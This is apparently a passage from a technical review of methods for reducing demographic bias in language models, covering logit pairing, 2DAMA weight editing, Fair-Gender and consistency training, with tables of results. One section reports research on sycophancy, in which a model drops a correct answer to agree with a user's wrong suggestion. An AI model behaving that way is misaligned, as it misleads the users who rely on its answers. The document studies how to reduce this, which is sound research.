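A reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every answer about men would not change its training loss. A gap between μ and μ′ may therefore come from such an offset rather than from a difference between the answers. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting each answer for the other person, such as by changing "he" to "she", and scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt.

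This version received the best ratings for equal treatment, but the model was still less even-handed than before reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining failures were disclaimers or unrequested remarks about the user's group. The penalty can miss such remarks because two answers can earn the same score for different reasons.

### Matching only interchangeable pairs

For a pair such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", the designer would rather have no penalty at all. Garg and colleagues tried to leave such pairs out by restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments, and it didn't work. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, let a language model choose the pairs instead. From a list of 77 words for social groups, they keep a swap only if GPT-2 finds the new sentence x′ at least as probable as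 the original x:

P(x′) ≥ P(x)

The idea is that a stereotype makes the targeted group's name unusually probable. A post that links Muslims to terrorism, for example, should become less probable when another group's name replaces "Muslims". The rule then drops the swap, and the classifier can still give the post a high score.

The researchers served as the raters themselves, and they agreed with GPT-2's choices to some extent. When GPT-2 gave the original name the highest probability, raters who saw the post with the name missing picked it from four options 75% of the time. When choosing the better of two swaps, they agreed with GPT-2 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

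Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then trained BERT classifiers with logit pairing at λ = 0.2 and measured their F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most hateful posts and raises few false alarms. On posts from Gab, a far-right social network, F1 was 73.3 both with no penalty and with the filtered pairs, but 70.0 with the method of Garg and colleagues. On posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, F1 was 78.5 with no penalty, 82.0 with the filtered pairs and 77.6 with the method of Garg and colleagues.

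The filter may account for only part of the gain on Stormfront. Pairing each post with a copy in which a random word replaced the group's name gave 80.6 there, so more than half of the gain could come from logit pairing in general. On Gab, random words gave only 66.5, which is better evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

The researchers also count the drop in the swap gap as a success. For the Gab classifier, the gap fell from 1.99 to 0.87 on neutral test sentences and from 2.22 to 0.75 on stereotypical ones. But group names are often not interchangeable in stereotypical sentences, so a small gap there could mean that the classifier ignores the group. It is also puzzling that a classifier that masks every group name has a reported gap of 1.99 on neutral sentences, the same as with no penalty, when it should have none. Perhaps the researchers left the test sentences unmasked.

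The rule is flawed because it works in only one direction. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" makes the sentence less probable, so the rule drops that swap. But if the training comment is "That's so straight", replacing "straight" with "gay" makes it more probable, so the rule keeps the swap. The penalty then pulls the scores of the same two sentences together after all.

A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are, so comments about a rarely mentioned group will tend to keep more swaps than comments about a frequently mentioned one. A better rule might require the original and swapped sentences to have similar probabilities after correcting for word frequency, but the paper doesn't test such a rule.

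Choosing pairs also doesn't help with the baker and the accountant, whose texts should match in tone but not in subject.

### Protecting the wanted signal

The method in *Dual Debiasing*, called 2DAMA, measures what a model should keep before it deletes anything. It has no matching penalty and no further training. It edits the weights of a finished model in four steps:

1. Give the model prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 professions that have a stereotype but no factual gender. Do the same with 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen".
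2. In each of about ten upper-middle layers, record the vector that enters the feed-forward part, a block that processes each position separately. Then search for the output vector that would make a gendered word most probable.
3. Find the directions in the layer's output that vary with these gendered vectors. For each direction, measure the covariance (how strongly it varies together) with stereotypical gender and with factual gender.
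4. Keep a direction if its link to the stereotype is weak compared with its link to factual gender, and delete the others. Build the deletion into the layer's weights, so that the edited model runs as before.

A threshold, t, sets how weak the link to the stereotype must be. With t = 0.05, a direction with a factual covariance of 10 and a stereotypical covariance of 0.2 has a ratio of 0.02 and stays. One with 0.5 and 0.4 has a ratio of 0.8 and goes. (The paper's text reverses this rule at one point, but its figure and its results fit the version given here.)

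In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, a few directions carried most of the factual gender signal, while the stereotype signal was spread over hundreds. In each edited layer, 2DAMA deleted between 304 and 782 directions and kept between 12 and 22. This removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender. The paper proves that the deletion would leave factual gender untouched if the two signals were conditionally independent and lay at right angles. Evidently the signals don't meet both conditions, which agrees with the shared neurons that Veloso and Schütze found.

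To see the effect on the model's output, the researchers gave each test word a score from −1 (feminine) to 1 (masculine) for stereotypical gender and another for factual gender. They then fitted

P("he") − P("she") = a × stereotype + b × fact + c

The table gives the two slopes for the original model, for an edit that deletes the stereotype without protecting anything, and for 2DAMA.

| Model | Stereotype (a): original | No protection | 2DAMA | Fact (b): original | No protection | 2DAMA |
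|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

2DAMA roughly halved the influence of the stereotype, but it also reduced the influence of factual gender by 36% to 40%. Its protection for factual gender clearly helped in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the loss of factual gender fell from 51% to 36%, while the reduction in the stereotype fell only from 60% to 51%. In Llama 3, the protection restored the influence of the stereotype and of factual gender in about equal proportion, as a weaker edit might have done.

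Translation into German and Czech is a harder test because it depends more on gender. The researchers edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, and measured how often it gave people in a sentence the right gender. The model was more accurate on stereotypical cases than on anti-stereotypical ones, and editing reduced this gap from 30.5 to 22.6 points in German and from 26.3 to 18.0 in Czech. General translation quality from English dropped slightly on a standard scale, from 86.7 to 85.1 for German and from 89.7 to 88.5 for Czech.

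But the edit also made the Czech translations worse for women than for men. The gap between them rose from 2.1 to 17.7 points without protection and to 14.6 with 2DAMA at t = 0.05. Raising t to 1, which keeps more factual gender information, reduced the gap to 7.2 points. In German, the same change left translations 10.1 points worse for men than for women. The best threshold therefore depends on the language, and a designer who tested only for stereotypes would have missed these gaps.

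A simpler protection is to keep the whole model close to its original state, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) do in *Bridging the Fairness Gap* with a method called Fair-Gender. They have GPT-3.5 write pairs of sentences about a man and a woman, and train a smaller model so that both sentences are equally close to neutral words such as "boss". They add to the training loss λ times the mean squared difference between the new and old hidden representations. Here λ weights preservation, so a larger value means less debiasing.

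Fair-Gender lowered BERT's stereotype score from 60.3 to 55.3, where 50 is ideal, and slightly raised its language score, from 84.2 to 85.3. Auto-Debias, which has no preservation term, brought the stereotype score closer to ideal, at 52.9, but cut the language score to 74.1. When the researchers removed the preservation term from Fair-Gender, accuracy on a sentiment task fell notably, as did a score that combines fairness and language ability. They did not test the model's knowledge of factual gender, which could well have suffered because the training pairs include "king" and "queen".

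Preservation of this kind can't tell a stereotype from a fact, since the original model contains both. Suppose a designer adds the term to a squared matching penalty on the same vectors. If some entry is +a for the baker and −a for the accountant, training minimises

(2s)² + 2λ(s − a)²

where s is the new value, and I have left out the task loss.

The solution is s = aλ/(λ + 2). At λ = 2, every difference between the two vectors shrinks by half, including differences in tone and subject. A preservation term therefore helps most when the matching is already narrow, because it then protects everything the matching doesn't target.

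### Holding one side fixed

Consistency training is meant instead to stop a model from changing its answer because of an irrelevant remark. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, apply it to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. They take a multiple-choice question, the clean prompt, and add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer. They then train the model to respond to this wrapped prompt as it did to the clean one.

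One version matches the answers. Before training, the model answers the clean prompts, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give those answers to the wrapped prompts. The other version matches the vectors that pass from layer to layer, with the loss

average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Here h comes from the model in training and h₀ from its original weights. Only the wrapped side receives gradients, and the target never moves, so the model can't close the gap by making its better answer worse.

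Both versions reduced sycophancy in most of the models. Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, originally resisted the user's wrong suggestion 70.4% of the time. Matching answers raised this to 80.0% and matching vectors raised it to 82.4%, and accuracy on clean questions also rose slightly. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started at 86.0%, matching answers raised the figure to 89.2%, but matching vectors made no clear difference (86.7%).

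Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this, because the user's suggestion was always wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested correct suggestions. They trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training, including the two described above. On questions the models got wrong unaided, a correct suggestion lost about as much influence as a wrong one.

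The reason is the same as for the baker and the accountant, since Gupta and colleagues write that every one of these objectives "is minimized by ignoring the cue". A fixed target protects the clean answer, but it doesn't teach the model when the added sentence is useful. They also tried training answers that took account of whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They see more promise in a reinforcement-learning method in which the suggestion is right half the time and the model is rewarded for correct answers rather than consistent ones.

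Demographic pairs raise a further problem because neither prompt is neutral. If the answer to a man is the fixed target, any assumption about men in that answer becomes the standard for women. Demir and colleagues note that some methods instead delete the attribute and use the answer to the shortened prompt as the target. This assumes that such a prompt exists and that the model behaves well on it.

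Sometimes it is reasonable to train a model to respond the same way with or without the sensitive word. A user who mentions being black while asking how to save money could get the answer the model gives when nobody mentions race, as long as the model doesn't assume that the user is white. This approach fails for the baker prompt, because the neutral version, "My friend is a person, and we", leaves out the occupation. A model trained to continue both prompts in the same way learns to ignore the occupation. Consistency training is therefore suitable only for pairs of prompts that should get the same answer.

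### Choosing λ

To choose the weight of any penalty, a designer has to measure both bias and relevance, using two sets of short prompts. In the first set, the token should not affect the property being measured, such as tone. In the second, the token should change the output, and nothing else in the prompt gives the same information. A prompt can belong to both sets if the designer measures tone and subject separately.

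The pairs need checking before use. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 demographic prompts in groups that were supposed to differ only in race. With the race word removed and "a" and "an" corrected, 91% of the groups still differed in some other way. A program can run the same check on any set of templates in seconds.

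Two reference models help interpret the results. One gets the same extra training on the same passages with λ = 0, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of the training. The other receives a placeholder in place of every sensitive token. Its relevance score is the score a model gets when it ignores the token, so a penalised model that scores no higher has probably reached the degenerate solution.

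The designer then trains models over a wide range of λ and plots bias against relevance, with one point per model. For example, λ could go from 0.01 to 100, roughly tripling each time. Repeating a few runs with different random seeds shows how much the points move by chance. The same plot can include different penalties, because the designer compares them at equal bias instead of equal λ.

In the earlier example with the absolute penalty, the probability of a cheerful word should be the same for both occupations, while the probability of "kitchen" should still differ by a large amount. The table gives both differences.

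| λ | Difference in tone | Difference in subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best choice is 0.05, the smallest weight that removes the difference in tone. Any larger weight only removes more of the subject. With real models the bias seldom reaches zero, so the designer should decide beforehand how much bias is acceptable and how much relevance the model must keep. The limit on bias can't be lower than the difference that random sampling produces between two sets of texts from the same prompt.

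If several values of λ meet both limits, the smallest is usually the safest. If none does, the penalty compares too much, and the designer should try a narrower penalty before searching for a better λ.

The chosen model then needs a test on new prompts, including some with sensitive words that were not on the training list and some with the word in a different position. In training, Gupta and colleagues always put the user's suggestion before the question. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, the two methods that match a model's internal computations removed less than a tenth of the suggestion's harmful influence.
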